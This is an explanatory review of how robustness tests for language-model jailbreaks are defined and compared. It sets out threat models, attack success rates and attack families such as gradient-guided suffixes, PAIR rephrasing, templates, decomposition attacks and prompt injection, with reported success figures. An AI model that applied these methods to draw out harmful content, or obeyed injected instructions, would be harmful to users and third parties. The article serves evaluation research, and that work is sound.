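# Unbounded attacks on language models and the problem of comparing them fairly

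## What is an attacker allowed to do in a robustness test?

A robustness test measures how well a machine-learning system does its job when an attacker chooses inputs to make it fail. An input designed to cause a mistake is called an adversarial example. Much of the work on these tests concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into fixed classes such as "cat" or "stop sign". *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the interest in small changes back to a finding by Szegedy and colleagues. They found that slightly altering the pixels of a picture that a state-of-the-art classifier labels correctly can make the classifier give a different label, although a person typically can't tell the two pictures apart.

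Researchers have since turned to large language models. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes the model produce the content anyway. The old rule that the attacker may only slightly alter a given input has nearly vanished. A harmful answer is unwanted whatever prompt produced it, so researchers almost always let the attacker send any text the system accepts, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*. An attack with this freedom is called an unbounded attack.

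### The parts of a threat model

A robustness test is meaningful only if its rules are set beforehand. Security researchers call these rules a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted actions, and gives others a standard for judging a defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. An unrestricted attacker could flip bits in the classifier's memory or swap the picture for a different one, which no defence against adversarial examples is designed to prevent. Critics have to keep to the threat model too, so if a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools it is useful to know about but doesn't refute the claim.

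A robustness test first needs to specify the attacker's goal. An attacker targeting a classifier may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label. In malware detection, the attacker only wants malicious programs labeled harmless, since nobody gains by having a harmless program flagged as malicious. For language models, *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, describes the goal as finding inputs that make the model violate safety policies and produce harmful content, with as little effort and as much generality as possible.

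An attacker's knowledge of a defence is separate from their access to the model. For example, an attacker may know exactly how a filter works but be able to reach it only through the public interface. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) place a range of "gray-box" cases between these two. They also note that some services return the probabilities of the words they generate, which helps an attacker a good deal.

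Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. The assumption leads to adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they face. Running existing attacks at their default settings against a new defence shows little, because their inventors tuned them to older defences. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) applies the same definition to language models and adapts its attacks to each model, though not to each request.

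Permitted inputs are where image tests and language-model tests part company. Gilmer and colleagues list five possible rules, from strict to loose:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation*: the attacker receives an example drawn from the data and may change it only in ways that no human can detect.
- *Content-preserving perturbation*: the changes may show, provided the content survives. Their case is a pirate who streams a boxing match and crops the picture to get past a copyright filter. The viewers don't mind the cropping.
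- *Non-suspicious input*: the attacker may make up anything that looks like a real input to a person.
- *Content-constrained input*: anything goes so long as it carries some payload, as a piece of malware must still do its damage.
- *Unconstrained input*: anything at all.

Only the two kinds of perturbation require an original input. A limit defined relative to that original is an input-dependent constraint. Other limits, such as a maximum prompt length, a fluency threshold, or a maximum number of queries, are input-independent constraints.

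Effort is a more recent addition to descriptions of what an attacker can do. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) includes the amount of computation among the attacker's capabilities, along with knowledge and constraints. One common unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps that does not depend on the hardware. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) uses FLOPs but notes that they may miss practical limits such as memory bandwidth, delay and how much of the work can run in parallel.

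Threat models for jailbreaks do restrict the attacker. The attacker in *SoK* cannot see the training data, retrain the model or write the opening words of its answer. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to a single message and forbids removing the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. None of these rules involves comparing a prompt with an original.

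### From C(x) to C

The classical test has a compact mathematical form. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a given picture and $C(x)$ the set of altered pictures that the attacker may submit in its place. Schwinn and colleagues define the quantity of interest as

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d_{out}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big),$$

where $d_{out}$ measures how far apart two outputs are. For a classifier it can simply be 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. The attacker looks through everything in $C(x)$ for the worst case, and $\delta^*(x)$ equals 1 as soon as a single permitted picture gets a different label.

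A standard choice of $C(x)$ lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Computers commonly store the red, green and blue values of a pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a stored value of 100 could become anything from 92 to 108. In symbols, the rule is $\|\tilde{x} - x\|_\infty \le 8/255$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, while other $\ell_p$ norms combine the changes in other ways. The set of all inputs within a fixed distance of $x$ is called an $\ell_p$-ball. Carlini and colleagues state the underlying assumption that changes this small do not alter what the picture shows, so a new label must be a mistake. They call the rule a highly limited model of real threats, but it is precise, and they think a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules.

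Finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable in most practical cases, so researchers bound it from above and below. An attack that finds a bad picture shows that the worst case is at least that bad. A certificate, which is a mathematical proof covering all of $C(x)$, shows that the worst case is no worse than some limit.

A language model is a different kind of function. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary $V$. Schwinn and colleagues describe it as a map

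$$f_\theta : V^* \to \mathcal{P}(R),$$

where $V^*$ is the set of token sequences of any length, $R$ the set of possible responses and $\mathcal{P}(R)$ the set of probability distributions over them. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The model builds its answer one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. One prompt can thus draw a refusal now and a full answer a minute later.

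For a harmful request $q$ the worst case then becomes, in the same notation,

$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in C}\; \Pr_{y \sim f_\theta(\tilde{x})}\big[J(q, y) = 1\big],$$

where $y$ is the model's answer and $J$ is the judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a successful attack. The permitted set is now $C$ and no longer $C(x)$. If $C$ is all of $V^*$, the attack is unbounded; $C$ might also be every prompt of at most 200 tokens. A cap on queries leaves $C$ alone and limits how much of it the attacker can try.

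In the definition that Boreiko and colleagues use, a jailbreak turns a malicious request into another prompt with the same intent, and the judge still checks the answer against the original request. But $q$ puts no limit on the wording or length of the prompt. Rando and colleagues point out that if every input were valid, a prompt that contains the harmful text and asks the model to repeat it would count as a success, even though it reveals no meaningful new weakness.

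Results about $C(x)$ don't automatically apply to $C$. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on a model's vulnerability from its robustness, assuming that every attacked input stays inside a ball around the original. Jailbreaks go outside that ball, and the paper states that its bound does not apply to them.

### Counting successes

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that the judge deems harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it for $n$ requests as

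$$\widehat{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big].$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the model's answer to request $i$ on attempt $t$. The bracket scores 1 if any of the $K_i$ attempts succeeds and 0 otherwise, and no request gets more than $K$ attempts. ASR is the fraction of requests for which the attack succeeded, not the fraction of answers that were harmful. It depends on both the number of attempts and the judge. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has an expected ASR of 1% with one attempt per request and about 60% with ninety. The judge can matter even more. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into rarely used languages ranked first of eight attacks under one judge and last under another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that even when everything is standardised,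 comparisons can mislead if the judge's error rates differ between models or attacks.

### Four families of attack

The common attacks in this literature differ mainly in which part of the prompt they change and what they require to change it.

Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens that a search procedure appends to the request. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), uses gradients to guide the search, so it needs white-box access to at least one model, though its suffixes sometimes work on others. PRS, from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, puts a prompt template around the request and finds the suffix by random search, without gradients.

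In the second family, another model does the rewriting. PAIR has an attacking model rephrase the whole request repeatedly, based on the target's replies. A fixed template wraps every request in the same text, such as a fictional scene, and needs no search once it is written. In the last family, people write and revise prompts by hand, often over several turns of conversation. Rando and colleagues, citing a 2024 study, say that manual attacks still beat automated ones at finding the worst inputs.

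The attack limits in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark have little in common. GCG was allowed 20 suffix tokens and 250 search steps with 512 candidates each, or 128,000 candidates in total. PAIR could draw at most nine answers from the target, and the template attack could draw one.

### "Unbounded" does not mean "larger"

It is tempting to think that language models are harder to test because the attacker has more inputs to choose from. A count shows that this can't be the whole story. Take a small colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels. It consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If each may move by up to 8 steps in either direction, it has 17 permitted values, and the picture has

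$$17^{3072} \approx 10^{3780}$$

permitted variants (ignoring the clipping of values that would fall below 0 or rise above 255). Now take a 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The number of possible suffixes is

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}.$$

The small perturbation ball around one small image contains far more inputs than the entire search space of a typical suffix attack. Prompts would need to be about 840 tokens long for there to be as many possible prompts as images in the ball.

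The number of inputs an attacker may try is a poor guide to how hard the attack is. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can follow the gradient to an image that fools the model while searching only a tiny part of the ball. Tokens are discrete, so gradients give much weaker guidance and the attacker falls back on something closer to trial and error. Schwinn and colleagues note that this undermines a check that evaluators of image defences used on their own work. They gave the attack an unlimited budget, which should defeat any defence, so if a defence survived, something was wrong with the test. The check no longer worked for language models, because in 2025 even unconstrained attacks could not break them without considerable manual effort.

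The set of prompts is finite in practice, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens that it can take in at once. Nguyen and colleagues set it to 2,048 tokens for two of their models, which with a vocabulary of 32,000 allows roughly $10^{9227}$ prompts. So a bound on prompts is easy to write down. The limit of 8/255 is justified because a picture changed that little still shows the same thing, but there is no agreed reason of that kind for limiting prompts to 20 tokens, or 840, or 2,048.

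## Why do jailbreaks have no bound tied to an original input?

Rando and colleagues argue that prompts have no counterpart to the pixel limit because the two kinds of test require different things of a model.

Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr first posted the paper as a preprint in February 2025. A workshop version, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, appeared the same year. In 2026 the paper became a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), under a blunter title to the effect that the field is not making any progress on language models. The paragraph about bounds hardly changed between the workshop and conference versions.

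### The argument step by step

For a picture, the correct answer depends on the picture. "Dog" is the right answer to a photo of a dog and the wrong one to a photo of a cat. An attacker who swaps a cat photo for a dog photo and gets the answer "dog" has therefore achieved nothing, which is the example that Rando and colleagues use. Let $c(x)$ be the correct label of a picture $x$, and let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all pictures that clearly show one of the classes. Ideally a classifier $f$ would satisfy

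$$\forall \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{X}: \quad f(\tilde{x}) = c(\tilde{x}).$$

Researchers can't test this directly. They know $c$ only for pictures that someone has labelled, and an attack keeps producing new ones.

The ball gets around the labelling problem. If changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ never alter what a picture shows, then every picture in the ball around $x$ has the same label as $x$. Testers can then check a weaker property:

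$$\forall x \in D,\ \forall \tilde{x} \in B_\varepsilon(x): \quad f(\tilde{x}) = c(x).$$

Here $D$ is a labelled test set and $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the $\ell_p$-ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. The right-hand side now has $c(x)$, which the tester already knows, instead of the unknown $c(\tilde{x})$. Gilmer and colleagues call this use of the ball "label propagation". They note that label propagation covers only a small fraction of possible images and that the rest are hard to evaluate automatically. Rando and colleagues therefore describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

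For jailbreaks, the requirement is that the model should never produce certain content. Let $H$ be the set of harmful answers. In the notation of the previous section, the property is

$$\forall \tilde{x} \in V^*: \quad \Pr_{y \sim f_\theta(\tilde{x})}\big[y \in H\big] \le \eta.$$

The tolerance $\eta$ is needed because a model samples its words at random, and almost any text has some tiny probability of coming out. A literal "never" would mean $\eta = 0$.

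This formula has no original $x$ and no correct label. If a model writes out instructions for building explosives, the tester knows it has failed, whatever the prompt was. One attacker may have got the instructions with a polite question and another with a page of gibberish, but measuring the distance between the two prompts would not help decide whether the answers are acceptable. The ball was used to extend the correct label of one input to its neighbours, which is unnecessary if refusal is correct for every input.

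The argument rules out only constraints tied to an original input. It still allows a maximum prompt length or a cap on queries, although each would need its own justification.

The same reasoning also allows attackers to change the model itself. Rando and colleagues point out that attackers on language models may now fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, or prune it by deleting some of its weights. Allowing this against an image classifier would be pointless, since the attacker could train the classifier to be inaccurate. But an attacker who wants harmful information from a language model succeeds if the altered model provides it, whether or not the model is still good at anything else.

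### Where the two cases fall in the 2018 taxonomy

Gilmer and colleagues wanted each of their five rules for attackers to come with at least one realistic scenario. They found scenarios for four.

| Rule | Is there an original input? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Yes | None found in a real product or service |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Yes | A harasser slips a compromising picture of someone past a social network's filter, and the victim must stay recognisable |
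| Non-suspicious input | No | A television advert contains sounds that make a voice assistant buy something, while people in the room notice nothing odd |
| Content-constrained input | No | A spammer draws an image from scratch that must still deliver the advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | No | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition, with whatever works |

The usual tests of image classifiers most closely resemble the indistinguishable perturbation setting, because the attacker receives a randomly drawn picture and may change it only slightly. The match is loose, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, for example, is hard to see but counts as a large change in any $\ell_p$ norm. Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that real attackers face such a limit.

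Jailbreaks belong at the other end of the table, among the unconstrained inputs. A spammer's payload has to be in the input, where a human reader will see it, whereas a jailbreaker's payload arrives in the model's answer and the prompt can be thrown away afterwards. This is why jailbreak tests check the answer and don't restrict the prompt. One could argue that the prompt also carries a payload, because it must convey what the attacker wants, and Boreiko and colleagues do require it to keep the intent of the original request.

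Attacks on text were tied to an original input before chatbots, so the move from pictures to text does not explain why the bound disappeared. Researchers attacked text classifiers, such as programs that decide whether a film review is positive or negative, by replacing a few words with synonyms. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes such an attack as a search for a text $x_{adv}$ that achieves the attacker's goal and satisfies a set of constraints $C_i(x, x_{adv})$, each of which takes the original text $x$ as an argument. In one of the paper's examples, changing "film" to "films" in a dismissive one-line review is enough to turn the prediction from negative to positive.

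Morris and colleagues observe that two different texts are never indistinguishable, so the strictest of the 2018 rules has no clear equivalent in writing. Word substitution fits the content-preserving rule best, though many of these attacks also aim to look unsuspicious. Like the pixel limit, preserving the meaning is supposed to keep the correct label the same, as it should for a review. But whether it does depends on the task. If a classifier has to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

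Attackers often broke the rule in practice. In one favourable film review, TextFooler, a synonym attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". The classifier then labelled the review negative, and this counted as a successful attack. But a human reader might well agree with the classifier, which would mean that the original label no longer applied.

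Morris and colleagues asked people whether such changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and another attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. When they tightened TextFooler's constraints to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The tighter version also had to pass a grammar checker, so changes of meaning don't explain the whole drop. Still, much of the original success rate depended on a loose standard for preserving meaning.

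Others check the labels directly. For *Is BERT Really Robust?*, human judges classified a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences, and the researchers calculated how often an altered sentence got the same label as its original. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) treats this agreement as a condition of validity. If people label altered texts less accurately than the originals, it considers a significant share of the attacks invalid. A jailbreak prompt doesn't need this check because it has no label to preserve.

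The opposite combination, an input-dependent property with no bound on the attacker, also exists. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a model must tell birds from bicycles. The attacker could submit any image that unmistakably showed a bird or a bicycle, which is a content-constrained input in Gilmer and colleagues' terms. The correct answer still depended on the image, but the image didn't have to be close to one that was already labelled, so a panel of people had to look at every submission. An attack would succeed only if the panel was unanimous and the model confidently gave the other label. The organisers planned to cap each team at ten attacks a day because people had to check them.

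The bird-or-bicycle contest shows that an input-dependent property does not logically require a ball around an original input. The ball saves labour by letting a computer do what would otherwise take a panel of judges. Jailbreak tests still need some of this labour, but the judge examines the output to learn whether it was harmful, whereas people in the contest examine the input to learn the right answer.

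### Does the safety property really ignore the input?

Rando and colleagues say that models should never generate harmful output, whatever the input. Several kinds of prompt make this premise harder to defend, including one from their own paper.

**Repeating harmful text.** If a prompt asks the model to repeat a harmful passage and the model does so, the answer lies in $H$ and violates the property above. To exclude this trivial attack, a tester has to compare the answer with the prompt, which makes the property depend on the input. Rando and colleagues don't offer a rule for this comparison and conclude that there is no clear universal standard for which prompts count as valid or novel.

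Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure that would settle this case. They judge an exchange by how much closer it brings the attacker to a forbidden answer. Let $q$ be a harmful question with correct answer $a^*$, and let $h$ be what the attacker has gathered from the exchange. Let $p(a^* \mid q)$ be the attacker's confidence in $a^*$ beforehand and $p(a^* \mid h, q)$ the confidence afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is

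$$\mathrm{IIL} = p(a^* \mid h, q)\, \log \frac{p(a^* \mid h, q)}{p(a^* \mid q)}.$$

If a model only repeats the attacker's text, the confidence doesn't change, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the leakage is 0. If the confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is $0.9 \times \ln 9 \approx 1.98$. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the ratio is again 9, but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea what the answer is.

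This handles the repetition prompt, but the measure depends on what the attacker already knew, which a developer can't observe. It also works only for harms that consist of information. Someone who types a racist slur learns nothing new when the model repeats it, but a developer may still not want the model to do so.

**Translating harmful text.** A translation falls somewhere between repetition and new content. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on ordinary tasks, such as translating, polishing and summarising, using 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories. The paper calls a task harmless if its intent, apart from any supplied material, complies with the usage policy. When asked to translate, the models produced harmful responses for 51% of the texts on average.

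Chu and colleagues count these responses as failures of the model. They cite an international translators' association whose code of ethics requires members to turn down material that could harm the public interest, such as texts on weapon production. They scored responses mainly with an automatic classifier of harmful content, backed by human checks. Their approach is close to the rule that certain content should never appear, no matter who supplied it.

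The rule is hard to accept in full. A court interpreter or content moderator may need an accurate translation of an extremist leaflet because it is extremist. But a user who can't read the original gains something from the translation, and a translated leaflet can reach new readers. The 51% figure is also weak evidence about dangerous knowledge, because Chu and colleagues generated the harmful texts with a small uncensored model, and anyone able to run that model could have produced similar texts.

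The models treated the supplied material very differently. Across the nine tasks, Qwen3 gave an average of about 3.9 harmful responses per harmful text, while Llama 3 gave about 0.2. Explicitly telling the models to check the material for safety substantially reduced the harmful responses. The models could therefore often apply the stricter rule when told to, but they did not share a default.

**Splitting a harmful task.** Glukhov and colleagues also studied the reverse problem, in which an attacker gets harmful help without a single harmful answer. In a decomposition attack, as they call it, the attacker's own model breaks a forbidden question into several that look harmless, puts them to a more capable model and combines the useful parts of the replies. The developer may have no objection to any individual reply.

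The experiment compared decomposition with PAIR, a rephrasing attack, on multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that stand in for dangerous knowledge. It included only questions that a safety filter flagged. With the same small model (Mistral-7B) as the attacker, decomposition leaked 0.95 on average on the biology questions and PAIR leaked 0.43. Decomposition also triggered the safety filters less often, 0.34 times per attack against 1.15 for PAIR. On the chemistry questions, the gap in leakage was smaller, 0.48 against 0.32, and not statistically significant.

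These models date from 2024, and answering a multiple-choice question correctly is much easier than building a working weapon, so the numbers are weak evidence about danger today. Whatever the numbers, an attacker can assemble a forbidden answer from several replies even if no single reply $y$ is in $H$. Whether a reply does harm then depends on what else the same person asks, possibly in separate conversations, and on what they intend to do with the answers. A property defined on single answers can't capture either of these.

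**Dual-use questions.** The right answer to a single question can depend on who is asking and why. A bank employee who trains staff to recognise fraud against elderly customers needs to know how the fraud works, and so does the fraudster. A model is more useful if it takes this context into account, but it has only the text of the conversation to go by, and an attacker can write any text, including a false account of who they are. Role-play and social engineering are among the jailbreak techniques that Rando and colleagues list.

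Even the answer itself may be harmful only in combination with the prompt. In a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge the whole answer can be the letter "C". No developer could put "C" into a set $H$ of texts that must never appear. For this reason a general definition has to let the forbidden set vary with the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues do so in their account of what they call a security adversary, a category that includes jailbreakers. They write $T_{\tilde{x}}$ for the set of impermissible answers to a prompt $\tilde{x}$, and in the notation used here their condition becomes

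$$\forall \tilde{x} \in V^*: \quad \Pr_{y \sim f_\theta(\tilde{x})}\big[y \in T_{\tilde{x}}\big] \le \eta,$$

where their own version has $\eta = 0$. The property from Rando and colleagues is the special case in which $T_{\tilde{x}}$ is the same set $H$ for every prompt.

**Prompt injection.** Language models increasingly read web pages, emails and files on a user's behalf and then take actions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such material so that the model does something the user never asked for, for example sending out private data. There is nothing wrong with sending an email as such. It is wrong if the user asked for a summary and right if the user asked for an email. If $u$ is the user's task, $z$ the text that the attacker planted, and $P(u)$ the set of actions that the task permits, the property is

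$$\forall u,\ \forall z: \quad \mathrm{actions}\big(f_\theta(u, z)\big) \subseteq P(u).$$

In prompt injection, the safety property plainly depends on the input. Yet Rando and colleagues describe attackers there as unbounded too, and nobody proposes keeping $z$ close to an original web page. So the reason they give for jailbreaks can't fully explain why bounds are missing.

A better explanation is that the attacker controls a different part of the input in each case. In prompt injection, the user's task $u$ determines the right behaviour, and the attacker can't change it. The set $P(u)$ stays the same however much the planted text changes, so the tester always knows the right answer. An attacker on an image classifier changes the picture that determines the correct label. A ball around the original picture is useful there because, without it, the tester doesn't know the right answer unless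 a person looks.

### A useful model has to read the prompt

A model that refuses every request satisfies the jailbreak property perfectly. Rando and colleagues call such a model safe but useless and say that any evaluation has to take usefulness into account, even though usefulness is subjective and depends on context. A realistic requirement therefore has a second half. For every prompt in some set $U$ of benign prompts, the model should also give a helpful answer:

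$$\forall \tilde{x} \in U: \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f_\theta(\tilde{x})}\big[u(\tilde{x}, y)\big] \ge \tau.$$

Here $u(\tilde{x}, y)$ measures how useful the answer $y$ is to someone who sent the prompt $\tilde{x}$, and $\tau$ is a minimum standard. Whether refusal is correct now depends on the prompt, just as whether "dog" is correct depends on the picture.

The bird-or-bicycle contest needed a similar rule. Its models could abstain when unsure, so a model that always abstained would never have made a mistake. Brown and colleagues therefore required models to classify 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, but let them abstain on any other picture without penalty. A chatbot developer has a harder problem, because benign prompts vary endlessly and each needless refusal annoys a user.

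Glukhov and colleagues calculated how much this reduces a model's usefulness under one simple defence. The defence passes on the model's real answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something harmless, such as an empty reply. To keep the expected leakage of one exchange within a chosen limit $\varepsilon$, it sets $t$ to $\varepsilon$ divided by the worst leakage that any question could cause (or to 1, if the worst case is already within the limit). If the worst leakage is 2 and the limit is 0.5, the defence gives a real answer a quarter of the time. Honest users then get a quarter of the usefulness they would get without the defence, assuming that empty replies are worthless to them.

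They also derive a ceiling on how much an honest user can learn under any defence that limits leakage in this sense. The user can learn a lot only if what they want to know differs from what the attacker wants to know, or if the answers make the attacker more confident of something harmless. A virologist and a would-be bioterrorist may ask about the same virus, in which case limiting what the bioterrorist can learn also largely limits what the virologist can learn.

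The premise that the safety property ignores the input is therefore too strong. It holds for a narrow class of content that should never appear, but fails for repetition, dual-use questions and ordinary helpful answers. This dependence on the input still doesn't justify restricting attacks to a ball of prompts around an original one, because closeness between prompts is a poor guide to the right behaviour. Replacing one word can turn a question about killing weeds into a question about killing a neighbour, while two prompts in different languages can ask for the same poison without sharing a word. A ball around a harmful request would contain some harmless prompts and miss nearly all of the harmful ones.

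Harmful requests do have a counterpart to label propagation, based on intent. If a request deserves a refusal, so does every paraphrase with the same purpose, however long or strange. Jailbreak testers rely on this when they start from a list of harmful requests and let the attacker rewrite them freely. Rando and colleagues' conclusion is therefore more defensible than the premise from which they derive it.

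### Is "never produce this" an easier goal?

Some researchers draw a much more optimistic lesson from the same contrast, and Rando and colleagues report this view among the objections to their paper. An image classifier has to label a picture of guacamole "guacamole" and must never give a cat that label, so it needs the correct answer in every context. To these researchers, preventing jailbreaks looks simpler because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for building explosives, regardless of context.

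This is partly true. A tester who knows in advance that an output is unacceptable doesn't need a correct label for each input, and a developer can block the output wherever it appears. Such a ban would be trivial for a classifier, because no picture can produce the label "guacamole" once the developer deletes it.

A language model has no such label to delete. Rando and colleagues reply that the same harmful knowledge can take many forms, such as a series of harmless questions. This makes it hard to define what it would mean for a model never to reveal something, let alone test it. Deleting the underlying knowledge is also hard. They note that a developer may want to remove what a model knows about bioweapons but keep its expertise in biology and virology, which shares much of the same knowledge.

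Optimists can point to representation engineering, in which researchers look inside the model for patterns of activity that accompany undesired behaviour and try to block them, whatever the prompt. If that worked reliably, it would be the kind of context-free ban the optimists have in mind. Rando and colleagues are sceptical because researchers once detected adversarial images by similar means, and newer attacks then got past the detectors. They also cite work from 2024 in which attackers overcame defences of this type in language models. That record is a good reason for caution about any particular method, but it doesn't prove that the approach must fail.

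The optimistic view is most plausible for content that almost no honest user needs, such as a complete production protocol for a nerve agent. The benign set $U$ barely overlaps with the forbidden content there, so a developer can block too much with little harm to honest users. The view is least plausible for ordinary fraud, hacking or chemistry, where the useful answer and the harmful answer may be the same text. In both cases, a shorter statement of the goal doesn't reduce the number of prompts an attacker can try. A ban on certain outputs has to hold for every prompt that anyone can write, whereas the standard image test only requires a classifier to hold up inside small balls around known pictures.

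## What goes wrong when attacks and defences are compared without a shared bound?

Image researchers who adopt the limit of 8/255 all let the attacker choose from the same set of inputs. Researchers who test language models have no such common limit, so each team makes its own choices, such as how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacker can see the weights. The resulting success rates often come from attackers with different capabilities, and comparing them can rank defences in the wrong order.

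### Risk as a function of the attacker's capabilities

Let $B$ stand for everything that a threat model lets the attacker know, have and do, and let $\mathcal{A}(B)$ be the set of attacks that stay within $B$. The risk of a defence $D$ is the highest success rate that any of these attacks can reach:

$$R_D(B) = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B)} \mathrm{ASR}(a, D).$$

Here ASR means the success rate that an error-free judge would measure. If $B'$ permits everything that $B$ permits, every attack in $\mathcal{A}(B)$ is also in $\mathcal{A}(B')$, so $R_D(B) \le R_D(B')$. Risk never falls as $B$ grows, because an attacker can leave any extra power unused.

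A real test runs only a few attacks, so the success rate it measures may be far below $R_D(B)$. It can't be higher, apart from sampling error and the judge's mistakes. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) notes that attacks developed against an undefended model and then replayed against a defended one give only a lower bound on the worst case.

To call defence $D$ safer than defence $E$, a researcher has to state the bound $B$ and show that $R_D(B) < R_E(B)$, or show that this holds for every $B$. Measured attack success rates are not enough to show this, even when both defences are tested under the same $B$. Suppose the best known attack succeeds 10% of the time against $D$ and 40% against $E$. The risk of $E$ is then at least 40%, but the risk of $D$ could be 90% if there is a stronger attack that nobody has found yet.

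An invented example shows how the choice of $B$ can reverse a ranking. Suppose the attacker can only send each harmful request in its original wording, as often as the rules allow. Defence P has a 3% chance of letting a harmful answer through on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. Defence Q always lets the model answer the same 20% of the requests and always blocks the other 80%. Two papers test both defences.

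| Invented example | Risk of P | Risk of Q | Safer defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 allows one attempt per request | 3% | 20% | P |
| Paper 2 allows 100 attempts per request | $1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$ | 20% | Q |

Both papers are right. P is safer up to seven attempts and Q from eight onwards. A reader who took P's 3% from the first paper and Q's 20% from the second would choose P, which would be a bad mistake if attackers make many attempts.

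Real models behave similarly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports an experiment on two Llama 2 chat models with 49 decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. With one attempt per request, the ASR stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. With 49 attempts, it rose as the settings became more random. More random settings gave more of the requests a small chance of success per attempt instead of almost none, which made at least one success in 49 attempts more likely.

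The same paper found this problem in a published comparison, where an attack called Generation Exploitation scored 89% against a Llama 2 model and GCG, the suffix attack, scored 31%. Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single answer. With 392 attempts, an attack with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. A fairer test would also let GCG try 392 of the suffixes it produces during its search.

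Repeating an unaltered request many times is a strong attack. When the researchers sent each of 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with very random sampling, the attack success rate was 83%. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same requests and model, also with about 50 attempts, and the best method reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Still, a new method that needs 50 attempts should beat 50 plain repetitions before anyone credits its design.

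### What a statement of capabilities has to cover

A threat model that supports comparisons has to settle at least these points:

- *Access*: whether the attacker sees only the model's text, also sees the probabilities of words, holds the weights, or may change the weights by fine-tuning or pruning.
- *Turns*: whether the attacker sends one message or holds a conversation.
- *Control of other text*: whether the attacker can write or remove the system prompt, or write the opening words of the answer. Someone who writes the opening words skips the point at which a refusal normally begins.
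- *Length*: how many tokens the attacker may send.
- *Attempts*: how many answers the attacker may draw for each request, and who or what picks the best one.
- *Knowledge of the defence*: whether the attacker knows that a defence exists and how it works.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence can by itself make a large difference to the success rate. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON, a defence against prompt injection. Their automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

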